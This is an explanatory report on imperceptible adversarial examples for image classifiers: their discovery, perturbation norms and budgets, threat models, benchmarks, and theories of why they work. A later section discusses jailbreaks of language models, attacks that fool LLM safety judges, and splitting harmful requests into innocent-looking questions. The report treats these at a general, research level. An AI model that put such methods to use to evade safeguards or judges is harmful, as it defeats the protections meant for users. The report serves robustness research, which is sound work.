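# Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in Robustness Research: Why They Are Used and How They Are Made

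## What is an imperceptible adversarial example?

An imperceptible adversarial example is an input to a machine learning model, usually an image, that someone has changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough that the model gets it wrong. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda, and GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network of the time, labelled the result a gibbon. The pattern was about as strong as the smallest brightness step that an ordinary image file can record. Researchers use such inputs to find weaknesses in models, to train models that resist them, and to test attacks and defences against each other. Most of this work is on image classifiers, which is also where most of the vocabulary comes from.

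### Images, classifiers and gradients

A computer stores a digital image as a list of numbers. A colour picture 32 pixels wide and 32 high has 1,024 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 3,072 numbers. Files usually store each one as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 to get values between 0 and 1. A change of one whole number in the file then becomes a change of 1/255, or about 0.004. A perturbation, written δ, is a second list of the same length. Adding it to the original image x, value by value, gives the altered image x + δ.

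A classifier takes in such a list and outputs a probability for each class. The probabilities add up to 1, and the class with the highest one is the model's answer. In a neural network, the output depends on the input and on many adjustable numbers called weights. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the output is for an image whose correct class is known. The most common loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct class, so it is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and 2.3 when it is 10%.

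The gradient of the loss gives, for each number the loss depends on, how fast the loss would rise if that number rose slightly. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights, moving them in the opposite direction to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the input. For the small picture above, this gradient has 3,072 numbers, one for each value in the image, and they show which values to raise and which to lower to make the model more wrong. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) describes an attacker who starts with a picture of an airplane, finds the direction that raises the probability of "cat", and changes the picture slightly in that direction.

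### The 2013 discovery

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) made these images famous. The team wanted to understand what deep networks, meaning neural networks with many layers, had learned, and was not looking for a security flaw. According to *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), they searched for the smallest change to an image that would alter the network's label for it, and expected to see changes to the background or the object's shape. Instead, the changes were almost invisible.

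Szegedy and colleagues tested a natural assumption that arguments about neural networks mostly left unstated. If a model has learned to classify an image, it should still give the right class a high probability after any change shorter than some small radius, because the new image shows the same thing. They call this smoothness, and they tested it with an optimisation routine that looks for the shortest change leading to a chosen wrong label. They ran it on networks for handwritten digits, ImageNet photographs and images from YouTube. For every sample they tried, on every network, they found an adversarial example that was hard to tell from the original, which contradicted the assumption.

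On AlexNet, the leading ImageNet network at the time, the average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065. Distortion here is the root mean square change, which is the square root of the average squared change across all the values in the image. Since those values run from 0 to 1, 0.0065 is less than two of the 255 brightness steps. The team published a random selection of the altered photographs, and AlexNet classified all of them as "ostrich".

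Any classifier will fail if its input gets noisy enough, so the team compared adversarial changes with random noise on MNIST, a standard set of small grey images of handwritten digits. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range from black to white, left the digits hardly readable, yet accuracy was still 51%. Adversarial changes of about 0.06, some sixteen times smaller, reduced accuracy to 0%. A second comparison, at nearly equal sizes, is more telling. Two of the team's small networks made no mistakes on their training images under random noise of 0.1, while adversarial changes of 0.058 and 0.065 made them misclassify every image. The errors therefore depend far more on the direction of the change than on its size.

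The same paper reported that many of the examples also fooled other networks, and that adding them to the training data seemed to help. Szegedy and colleagues were less sure why a network that does well on new test images can fail on inputs very close to each of them. They guessed that the failing inputs are so rare that a test set almost never contains one, yet so finely scattered that one lies close to nearly every image, as rational numbers lie close to every point on a line. They said they had no deep understanding of how often such inputs occur.

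Biggio and Roli date the first adversarial examples to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen wording changes could get a spam email past a simple filter and leave it readable. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, a written-up lecture, Goodfellow (2018) credits Battista Biggio's group with finding gradient-based attacks on neural networks at about the same time as Szegedy. Biggio's paper came out earlier in 2013 than Szegedy's, though Goodfellow has seen a 2012 email about Szegedy's result.

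*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, online version 2017) starts from an attacker with something to gain, such as a criminal who wants a malicious PDF file to pass a detector. The attacker follows the gradient of the detector's score towards "harmless" while staying within a set distance of the original file. Adding five to ten keywords to the file was nearly always enough to evade a linear detector, which is a common kind. The group also altered a handwritten "3" until a classifier labelled it a "7". The distance limit represented the attacker's effort or the need to keep a spam message intelligible, not whether anyone could see the change.

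### Measuring the change

Phrases such as "shortest change" and "maximum distance" need a measure of size, or norm. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three in wide use. For a perturbation δ with entries δ₁ to δₙ:

- L0 is the number of entries that are not zero, so it counts how many values have changed and ignores by how much. (Carlini and Wagner themselves count whole pixels, treating a pixel as changed if any of its three colours is.)
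- L2 is the ordinary Euclidean length, √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²).
- L-infinity is the largest single change, max |δᵢ|. An attacker held to it may alter every value in the image, but none by more than the limit.

The limit on the size of the change is called the budget, written ε. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual definition, in which x′ is an adversarial example for x if the distance between them is at most ε and the model misclassifies x′. Many papers also require that the model classified x correctly. The definition assumes that a change within the budget never alters what the picture shows, so the altered copy keeps the original's label without anyone having to look at it.

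Some budgets have become standard. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares models at 8/255 in L-infinity, or 0.5 in L2, on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 colour pictures in ten classes. It uses 4/255 in L-infinity on ImageNet, which has larger pictures and a thousand classes.

If all n values in an image change by the full ε, the L2 length of the change is ε√n. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so with ε = 8/255 the length is √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. An ImageNet image at the common size of 224 by 224 has 150,528 values, so with ε = 4/255 the length is √150,528 × 4/255, or about 6.1. The ImageNet budget therefore allows half as much change to each value but three and a half times the total length. Because L2 length depends on image size in this way, comparing changes across images of different sizes requires a measure that adjusts for the number of values, such as the distortion figure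 of Szegedy and colleagues, which divides by that number.

A change that is small under one norm can be large under another. On CIFAR-10, an L2 budget of 0.5 is less than a third of 1.74, the largest L2 distance possible under an L-infinity budget of 8 brightness steps. If the attacker spreads the 0.5 evenly over the image, each value moves by only about 2.3 steps. But the same L2 budget also lets the attacker change one colour value of one pixel by 127 steps, while the L-infinity budget allows at most 8.

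### Stating the attack

The budget is one part of a threat model, the stated rules for an attacker. Carlini and colleagues divide a threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and argue that claims about a defence mean little without one. For instance, if there were no limit on the changes, an attacker could paint a different object into the picture, and every defence would fail.

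An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack requires a specific one. Goodfellow illustrates the difference with a door that uses face recognition. An intruder gets in only if the system mistakes them for someone with access, not for a random stranger.

Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker may see all the output probabilities, only the top label, or no outputs at all. Goodfellow complains that authors use "black box" for different amounts of access, and asks them to specify which they mean. The white-box case is the stricter test, because a model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge will also withstand one with less, but not vice versa.

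A classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images it classifies correctly, and its robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly when an attacker may change each image within the threat model's budget. In Bunzel's comparison, which draws on a public catalogue of models called RobustBench, the most robust CIFAR-10 model at a budget of 8/255 has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%. The attack can therefore make the model misclassify about one in five of the images it would otherwise get right. The best ordinary model, which isn't trained to resist attacks, reaches 99.5% on clean images.

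Clean accuracy is a simple count, but robust accuracy depends on the attack used to measure it, in this case AutoAttack, a fixed set of four methods. A damaging change may exist even if the attack doesn't find it, so measured robust accuracy is usually an upper limit on the true value, and a stronger attack may produce a lower figure.

### What the term covers

Goodfellow coined the phrase "adversarial example" while helping to write the 2013 paper, where it meant a real image with a tiny change. He now uses the broader definition from the 2017 OpenAI post he co-wrote, which covers any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. His photograph of an apple in a mesh bag qualifies, although he altered nothing in it, because he had looked for a scene that would confuse a vision model. The only label the model gave was "material". An input also counts under this definition if the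 model gets it right, so it makes sense to speak of a model's error rate on adversarial examples.

Researchers still define the term differently. In *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) keep the requirement that the input should look valid to a person. Biggio and Roli, who come from computer security, regard it as a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. They point out that an attacker who can change the input by a certain amount will more likely use the full amount to make the model confidently wrong. This report follows Goodfellow's broad definition, an input designed to make a model give a wrong answer. Unless the text says otherwise, however, the term refers to the narrower kind, made by slightly changing an input the model handled correctly.

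Calling an adversarial example "imperceptible" makes the further claim that people do not notice the change under stated viewing conditions. A small norm does not establish this. Carlini and Wagner say that no distance measure matches human perception perfectly. Goodfellow and colleagues, in the paper with the panda, also attacked MNIST digits with an L-infinity budget of 0.25, a quarter of the way from black to white, and changes of that size are easy to see. They justified the budget by saying that people could still read the digits, which is a different test from whether people notice the change.

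## Why do researchers study small perturbations?

Researchers usually test a classifier on images held back from training. These come from the same source as the training images, so a good score shows only that the model can handle similar images. Attackers choose their own inputs, and ordinary users take photographs unlike any in the dataset. Researchers therefore want to know how a model behaves on images outside the test set, but those images have no labels. Small perturbations avoid this problem because an image changed imperceptibly keeps the label of the original.

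### Copying labels from nearby images

The argument runs as follows:

1. A model's behaviour on inputs outside the test set matters.
2. Scoring the model on such an input requires the right answer. For pictures of objects the answer comes from people, who are slow and expensive, and every new model needs a fresh set of attack images.
3. An image very close to a labelled one shows the same thing, so it has the same label.
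4. A program can therefore search the neighbourhood of a labelled image and count any answer that differs from the copied label as an error.

Goodfellow calls this propagating labels. The idea goes back to "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples", which compares training on adversarial examples to active learning. In active learning, a person labels new inputs that the model selects. Adversarial training replaces that person with "a heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points".

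The argument depends mostly on step 3. Goodfellow and colleagues give a strong reason to accept this step for the smallest changes. Ordinary image files cannot record changes smaller than 1/255, so a classifier should not respond to them. The common budget of 8/255 is eight times larger, so it requires the looser claim that people would still see the same object. A later section covers experiments with people that test this claim.

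If step 3 holds, one label covers many images. Within a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can stay the same or move by up to eight steps in either direction, which gives up to 17 settings. A single label then covers up to 17^3,072 images, or about 10^3,780. That is still a tiny share of the roughly 10^7,398 possible images of that size.

### Goodfellow's toy game

Goodfellow's 2018 keynote presents this kind of test as a game. The attacker adds a perturbation of size at most ε to a clean test image, and the defender has to classify the result correctly. The set of images the attacker can reach is called a norm ball. Goodfellow calls the game "the drosophila of adversarial machine learning", after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is easy to work with. He considers the game interesting for basic research because it is clear and difficult, but he does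 not consider it a current, applied security problem. The security objection discussed later starts from the same point.

If the purpose is to copy labels, a small budget is a drawback. Goodfellow recommends making ε as large as possible without changing the classes, because a larger ε covers more of the input space. He calls it a common misconception that researchers want the changes to be imperceptible. Ideally, he would test every possible input if he could label them all. Imperceptible changes are a safe case for copying labels, since a change that nobody notices cannot alter what people call the picture.

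Researchers choose a norm for the same purpose. A good norm for copying labels puts harmless changes close to the original and changes of class further away. On MNIST, Goodfellow used this standard to compare norms, including L1, which is the sum of the sizes of all the changes. He left out the 1s because many of them look like 7s. For each norm, he found the closest pair of digits from different classes. He also took a 4 and added random noise of up to 0.3 to every pixel.

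| Pair of images | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 7, closest in L0 | 63 | 35.0 | 4.86 | 1.0 |
| 7 and 9, closest in L1 | 91 | 19.9 | 3.21 | 0.996 |
| 4 and 9, closest in L2 | 110 | 21.7 | 2.83 | 1.0 |
| 4 and 9, closest in L-infinity | 121 | 34.0 | 3.82 | 0.76 |
| 4 and the same 4 with noise | 784 | 116.0 | 4.8 | 0.3 |

In L2, the noisy 4 is 4.8 away from the original, while one of the 4s is only 2.83 away from a 9. An L2 budget large enough to allow the noise would let an attacker turn that 4 into the 9, and the test would mark the model wrong for answering "9". L0 and L1 have the same problem. In L-infinity, the noise is closer, at 0.3, than the nearest digit of another class, at 0.76. Goodfellow attributes this to the L-infinity limit stopping the attacker from concentrating the change on a few pixels and so erasing or drawing a whole stroke.

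The example favours L-infinity because noise spread evenly over the image is small under that norm. Goodfellow concedes that L0 and L1 do better in other examples, and says he mainly wants to discourage L2. He also limits the advice to recognising objects in pictures. For malware, the relevant changes are those that leave the program working. A budget below 0.76 can still be unsafe. An image halfway between that 4 and that 9 is 0.38 from each, so at a budget of 0.38 it would get both labels. Goodfellow and colleagues used a budget of 0.25 on MNIST, which is below 0.38.

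Goodfellow hoped that some simple method would win the toy game and also do well on inputs that are hard to label. By 2018 the best results came from training directly on the game's score, and these defences did not hold outside the norm ball. Even the MNIST model regarded as highly robust in L-infinity failed when attackers switched to L1. This weakens the comparison with the fruit fly, which is useful to geneticists because much of what they learn from it carries over to other species.

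### What researchers use the game for

**Finding the worst case.** An ordinary test measures the average loss over the test images. Carlini and colleagues define worst-case loss by letting an attacker choose the most damaging change to each image before taking the average:

average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

Here f is the model, y the correct label and L the loss. The two averages can differ enormously. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, while an attacker who searches for it may find it quickly. If a capable attacker cannot make the system fail, chance is unlikely to do so either. But a system that withstands random noise may still fail under attack, as the 2013 comparisons showed. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against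 Weak Attacks* (2018) treats the worst case within a budget as a simpler stand-in for the real goal, a model with no disastrous failures anywhere.

**Generating training data.** Developers can train on adversarial examples like any other labelled images, because each one has the same label as the original image. When Goodfellow and colleagues did this on MNIST, one network's error rate on clean digits fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. That benefit has not lasted, and Goodfellow notes in his keynote that the strongest recent defences tend to lower clean accuracy. He sees a more lasting benefit in semi-supervised learning, where only some of the training images have labels and where a method based on adversarial perturbations came first in a large comparison.

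**Comparing attacks and defences.** As Carlini and colleagues point out, a stated threat model gives critics a definite claim to refute. If a defence is said to withstand L2 changes of up to 1.5, an attack refutes the claim only if it succeeds within that limit. Success under another norm is still worth reporting, but it does not break the defence. Shared rules also let researchers rank many models together. Bunzel lists 98 defended CIFAR-10 models from 2018 to 2024, all scored at 8/255 with the same attack. Their mean robust accuracy is 53.44%, about 22 points below the best model's.

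Scores like these can also show a lack of progress. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini shows the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 over time. In 2020 the trend looked roughly linear and pointed to about 90% within a few years, but it then levelled off. His earlier keynote, *Making and Measuring Progress in Adversarial Machine Learning*, proposes measuring progress by how much researchers learn rather than how much robustness they gain. By that standard a broken defence can still be useful. Researchers learned from several of them about gradient masking, in which a defence spoils the gradients that attacks rely on without removing the model's errors.

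Researchers use small perturbations to study what networks learn. Goodfellow compares classifiers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading the questioner's body language. Adversarial examples can expose a model that gets the right answer for the wrong reason. Carlini and colleagues add that these examples measure a gap between people and machines that ordinary accuracy hides, since a model can beat people on clean images but do no better than guessing on adversarial ones.

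In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and adjusted it until a network was more than 90% sure that it showed a given class, such as "cat". They repeated this many times and estimated the number of independent directions in which the resulting images varied. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the estimate was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. The network therefore assigns the label "cat" to a vast range of images that look like noise to people. The comparison probably overstates the gap between the network and people, because people would also recognise many cat pictures that are not natural photographs. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones classified a narrower range of images as a given class, but even for the most robust, that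 range was far wider than the range of real photographs. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), which examines robust ImageNet classifiers, supports the same conclusion, that resisting small changes does not make a network sort images as people do.

### What research on language models lacks

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, call robustness within the norm ball necessary but not sufficient for robustness in general. A model that fails against tiny changes will also fail against an attacker who can make those changes and others, but a model that withstands tiny changes may still fail against larger ones. Carlini and colleagues say that a model that fails within the ball will almost certainly fail under realistic threats too. An exception could be an attacker who cannot make such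 fine changes, such as someone holding a printed picture up to a camera.

Rando and colleagues say that even this toy problem remains largely unsolved after a decade, and that research on large language models lacks the features that made it manageable. One of those features is a clear goal for the attacker, who succeeds in the image problem when the model gives the wrong label. Success is harder to define for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past a model's safeguards and make it produce harmful content, because "harmful" has no formal definition.

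The space of attacks on language models also has no obvious boundary. An attack on an image classifier must leave the correct answer unchanged, and researchers enforce this by keeping the perturbation within a norm ball. A language model should never give bomb-making instructions, whatever the input, so the attacker does not have to stay close to any original text. Some researchers even let the attacker retrain the model. But an input can produce harmful text without revealing a weakness, for example by asking the model to repeat a harmful passage.

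Scoring attacks on language models is harder too. Researchers often ask another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Rando and colleagues note that many such judges count any answer that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless, and that an attack may fool the judge as well as the model. A defence that used the same judge as its filter would automatically get a perfect score. Searching for attacks is also less reliable, because text consists of separate symbols, so an attacker cannot use a gradient to change a word slightly, as they can with a pixel. In 2025 people were still finding stronger jailbreaks than automated methods did. Carlini says in the talk that he can establish within two days whether an image defence works, but doesn't think anyone can do the same for a language model.

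Rando and colleagues also report four opposing views. One is that the problems look harder only because researchers have moved from toy problems to real security. Researchers could have invented toy problems for language models, such as jailbreaks with a fixed-length prefix, but mostly chose not to. Another is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial images, because an image model must label guacamole correctly and never give a cat that label, while a language model only has to avoid certain outputs. Rando and colleagues reply that the same dangerous knowledge can take many forms, and an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions.

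Others think that layers of filters may make failures rare enough. The reply is that complicated, secret systems are hard for outsiders to test, and that other areas of security have suffered serious breaches after keeping researchers out. Some also point out that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true on average, but see little improvement in the worst case. However, they also argue that nobody can measure the worst case well for these models, which weakens their reply.

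They recognise at least two valid reasons for research on attacks and defences, and want each paper to state which one it serves. A paper about real-world security can show that an attack causes clear and immediate harm, even if nobody can define the harm precisely. A paper meant to advance scientific understanding should choose a formal problem that others can measure, as the norm ball was for images. *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models* (2019) had already drawn a similar distinction, and noted that machine learning experts usually know it but people in media and policy often miss it. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) likewise calls for measurable sub-problems, along with shared benchmarks and public leaderboards. In his talk, Carlini also warns people who work on the safety of language models to avoid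 any goal that would require them to solve adversarial examples first.

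## Why can a tiny change fool a neural network?

Researchers do not agree on why small perturbations fool neural networks. Their proposed explanations involve the model's arithmetic, the training data, the geometry of high-dimensional spaces and the way networks store what they learn. Several of these can be true at once, but they lead to different predictions about what would make a model robust.

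### Many small changes that add up

The simplest classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. The total, w·x, is the score, and its sign determines which of two classes the classifier picks. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. Under an L-infinity budget of ε, an attacker raises the score most by adding ε to every value with a positive weight and subtracting ε from every value with a negative one. If there are n weights of average magnitude m, the score changes by εmn, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out. This change grows with n, so the same budget has a larger effect on an image with more values.

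Suppose each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values has a weight of size 0.01 and can change by at most 8/255. Changing one value by that much moves the score by only about 0.0003. If every change has the same sign as its weight, the score moves 3,072 times as far, or about 0.96. If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.017. The matched changes therefore move the score √3,072, or about 55, times as far as the random ones.

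Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017), in *The Robustness of Deep Networks*, report the same ratio for non-linear classifiers. With d input values, random noise must be about √d times as long as the smallest adversarial change to alter the answer. They also show that an attacker who can combine only m randomly chosen directions needs a change √(d/m) times as long as the smallest one. With 30 directions and 3,072 input values, that is about ten times as long, so an attacker limited to a few random directions can still find fairly small harmful changes.

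Deep networks are not linear, but designers build them from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues moved one handwritten digit along an attack direction and plotted the network's score for each class. The scores changed in nearly straight lines, and the wrong answers stayed the same over a wide range. This counts against the guess by Szegedy's team that the failing inputs are scattered as finely as the rational numbers. The near-straight lines also explain why the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack, works, and why models with similar weights often fail on the same examples.

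For comparison, Goodfellow and colleagues tested a radial basis function network, which responds strongly only near particular points. At a budget of 0.25 on MNIST, it got 55.4% of the attacked digits wrong, but its average confidence in those wrong answers was 1.2%. A more linear network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The radial basis function network is not a practical remedy because it generalises poorly to new images.

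The arithmetic doesn't explain why images lie so close to the boundary between classes. In the example above, a shift of 0.96 changes the answer only if the original score is below 0.96. The attacker has to move each value by about four brightness steps if the score is 0.5, but by more than 40, which anyone would see, if it is 5. According to the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), small perturbations are enough to change any linear classifier's answer when the score is much smaller than the length of the weight vector.

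*A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) attributes adversarial examples to a boundary that lies close to the data, whatever the number of dimensions. It uses images with only two values, where infinitely many straight lines separate the classes perfectly, but some pass much closer to the images than others. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) also argues against the linear account. As Salvatore and colleagues summarize it, the paper proposes that the boundary tilts towards the data along directions in which real images hardly vary.

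There is also experimental evidence against a purely linear explanation. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes that some linear classifiers are not vulnerable. Salvatore and colleagues add that attacks that take many small steps outperform single-step attacks. On a truly linear model, a single step would be the best possible attack.

### Useful patterns that people cannot see

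Fawzi and colleagues describe a toy problem that suggests why training might produce such a boundary. Each picture shows either a vertical or a horizontal stripe, and the pictures with vertical stripes are brighter overall by an amount too small to see. A linear classifier cannot recognise the direction of the stripe, but it can detect the difference in brightness by adding up the pixels. It classifies every picture correctly this way, but an attacker can fool it by changing the brightness imperceptibly.

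Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that ordinary image datasets are full of such patterns. They call adversarial vulnerability "a direct result of our models' sensitivity to well-generalizing features in the data". A feature here is any function f that turns an image into a number, shifted so that its average is zero. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, meaning that it correlates with the correct label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker chooses the worst allowed perturbation of each image. A useful feature whose average does not stay positive under this attack is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards a model for using any useful feature, robust or not.

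To test whether non-robust features are enough for classification, they built a training set that looks mislabelled:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose another class, such as "cat".
2. Perturb the image slightly until an ordinary network classifies it as a cat.
3. Store the image, which still looks like a dog, with the label "cat".
4. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

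They chose each image's new class either at random or by a fixed rule that, for example, made every dog a "cat". The new networks' accuracy on unaltered test images was as follows.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards a class set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

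The fixed rule gives lower scores but stronger evidence, because a network that learned what dogs visibly look like would label real dogs as cats and do worse than guessing, which would give 10% on CIFAR-10. A score of 43.7% means that the network learned mostly from the perturbations, and that what it learned also holds for normal photographs.

In a companion experiment, the team removed non-robust features from the data. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted it until a robust network's last internal layer responded to it as it did to the original. A network trained in the ordinary way on these new images had good clean accuracy and considerable robustness. When they built the images with a non-robust network instead, the resulting network again had good clean accuracy but almost no robustness. Since the training method was the same in both cases, the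 data must account for much of the difference.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) answered other researchers' published objections in *Discussion and Author Responses*. Goh (2019) raised the possibility in *Robust Feature Leakage* that the perturbations carry faint traces of visible features. If the labels are random, visible features start out unrelated to them, so even a slight push towards the new label creates a correlation that a network can learn. Goh found that this leakage could account for a small part of the accuracy in the random version. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the fixed rule prevents leakage because it makes the visible features point firmly to the wrong class, and a small perturbation cannot reverse them.

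Preetum Nakkiran showed that adversarial examples can also be plain errors. He constructed some that do not fool other models, and a new network trained on them could not learn to classify real images. He also made a dataset on which networks became vulnerable only if some labels were wrong or the network overfitted, meaning it learned accidental patterns in its training set. Engstrom and colleagues accept this and say they never meant to rule out such causes. This position is weaker than the original paper's claim of a "direct result". The remaining claim is that fixing such errors will not be enough as long as models also use non-robust features.

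Eric Wallace suggested that the new network simply copies the old one's knowledge through its labels, and showed that networks can learn from other kinds of wrongly labelled data too. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the effect appears even when the two networks have different designs, so the new one must be copying features, as they had proposed, rather than weights. Their reply is convincing, though they concede that networks can also learn from wrong labels without adversarial examples.

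More recent evidence comes from privacy research on model inversion attacks, which try to reconstruct training images, such as faces, from a trained network. In *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) trained face-recognition networks with a method that rewards non-robust features. On one large network, the share of successful reconstructions fell from 84% to 6.5%. The networks were more accurate than those with competing privacy defences, but easier to fool with adversarial examples. We would expect this if networks can classify faces by patterns that mean nothing to people. However, the study used vulnerability to adversarial examples to measure how far a network relied on non-robust features, so its results assume that the two are linked rather than test it.

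### Why rare errors can be close to everything

Another explanation starts from the fact that even good classifiers make some mistakes. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied an artificial dataset simple enough for a proof, with two classes that lie on two spheres, one inside the other (*Intrinsic Geometric Vulnerability of High-Dimensional Artificial Intelligence*, 2018). They proved that, for any model with a given error rate, there is a limit on how far the average point can be from the nearest error. This limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√d as the number of dimensions d grows. The networks they trained came close to this limit.

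If a model's errors fill a cap around the North Pole of a globe and cover 1% of its surface, a point on the equator is about 78 degrees from the nearest error, or 1.4 times the globe's radius. On a sphere in 3,072 dimensions, however, nearly all the surface lies very close to the equator, so a cap that covers 1% of it must reach almost to the equator. The typical point is only about 0.04 radii from an error. Errors in any other arrangement would be even closer on average. Reducing the error rate a hundredfold, to 0.01%, increases the distance only to about 0.07 radii.

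*Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* describes a related argument based on random noise. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 makes a model misclassify a CIFAR-10 image 1% of the time, and the boundary nearby is flat, then the boundary is only about 0.23 away from the image. The noise itself has an L2 length of about 5.5. Any model that sometimes fails in noise should therefore have adversarial perturbations much smaller than the noise.

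Gilmer and colleagues say that, for their spheres, vulnerability follows logically from the amount of test error. For real photographs, however, test error alone cannot determine robustness. Salvatore and colleagues include a CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0%. The most robust model in Bunzel's comparison has a similar error rate on ordinary test images, yet still gets about three-quarters of the images right under attack. This objection does not apply to the argument from noise, since the two networks may differ greatly in how often they fail on noisy images.

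### A proof for untrained networks

Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that small perturbations can change the answers of networks that have not learned anything. A convolutional network applies the same small sets of weights at every position in an image. "Most" in the title refers to networks with random weights, as they are before training. The theorem covers networks with two classes and makes these assumptions:

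- The weights come from the normal distribution that developers commonly use to start training.
- The number of layers is fixed, and the layers do not widen much from one to the next.
- The image has enough positions.
- The activation function, which each layer applies to its results, is smooth. This excludes the widely used ReLU, which has a kink at zero, but allows smooth versions of it.

For any input whose values are between −1 and 1, a single gradient step of bounded length changes the network's answer with a probability of at least 0.95. If most of the values are not close to zero, the step's length is of the order of ‖x‖/√d, which is essentially as small as it can be. Here ‖x‖ is the L2 length of the input and d is the number of values in it.

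The core of the proof starts with two bounds that hold with high probability: the network's output is at most a constant a in absolute value, and its gradient has a length of at least C. Within 2a/C of the input, the gradient changes by at most C/3, so its length stays at or above 2C/3. An attacker who follows the gradient for a distance of 2a/C therefore moves the output by at least 4a/3, which is enough to change its sign.

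The theorem proves the linear explanation for one kind of network, in which the function is nearly linear around the input and steep relative to its output. It also shows that small perturbations can fool a network that has learned no patterns from data. But training changes both the outputs and the gradients, so the theorem does not prove that trained networks are vulnerable for the same reason.

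### Features that share directions

Researchers who study the inside of networks often treat a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's outputs. Ilyas and colleagues use the word differently, to mean a function of the image. A layer with m outputs has room for only m directions at right angles to each other. A network can represent more features than that by placing them at other angles, which researchers call superposition, but the features then interfere. If seven features are spread evenly around a plane, neighbours are about 51 degrees apart, and activating one at strength 1 adds about 0.62 to the reading for each neighbour. The interference stays small on normal inputs because few features are active at once, but an attacker can increase it by activating many of them together.

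Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this on an artificial task. Each input lists amounts of evidence for several classes, and the right answer is the class with the largest total. This let them recompute the right answer after every attack, which is impossible with photographs. They made small networks pass the evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes, and calculated the best attack in advance from the angles between the features. A standard search found attacks that pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means identical and random directions score about 0. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples at any budget they tried.

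Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, with a narrow layer before the final answer. For CIFAR-10's ten classes, the angles between the class directions predicted how attacks would affect the other classes when the layer had two dimensions (a correlation of 0.89), but barely did so when it had ten (0.16). The networks were still vulnerable at ten dimensions, since these figures come from successful attacks, but interference between the classes explained little there. Strong weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, had a similar effect to a narrow layer. As it reduced the effective number of dimensions from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but say they have not shown it to be necessary.

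Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that the primary cause of adversarial examples may be superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. They trained toy networks to store up to 100 features in 20 dimensions. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition.

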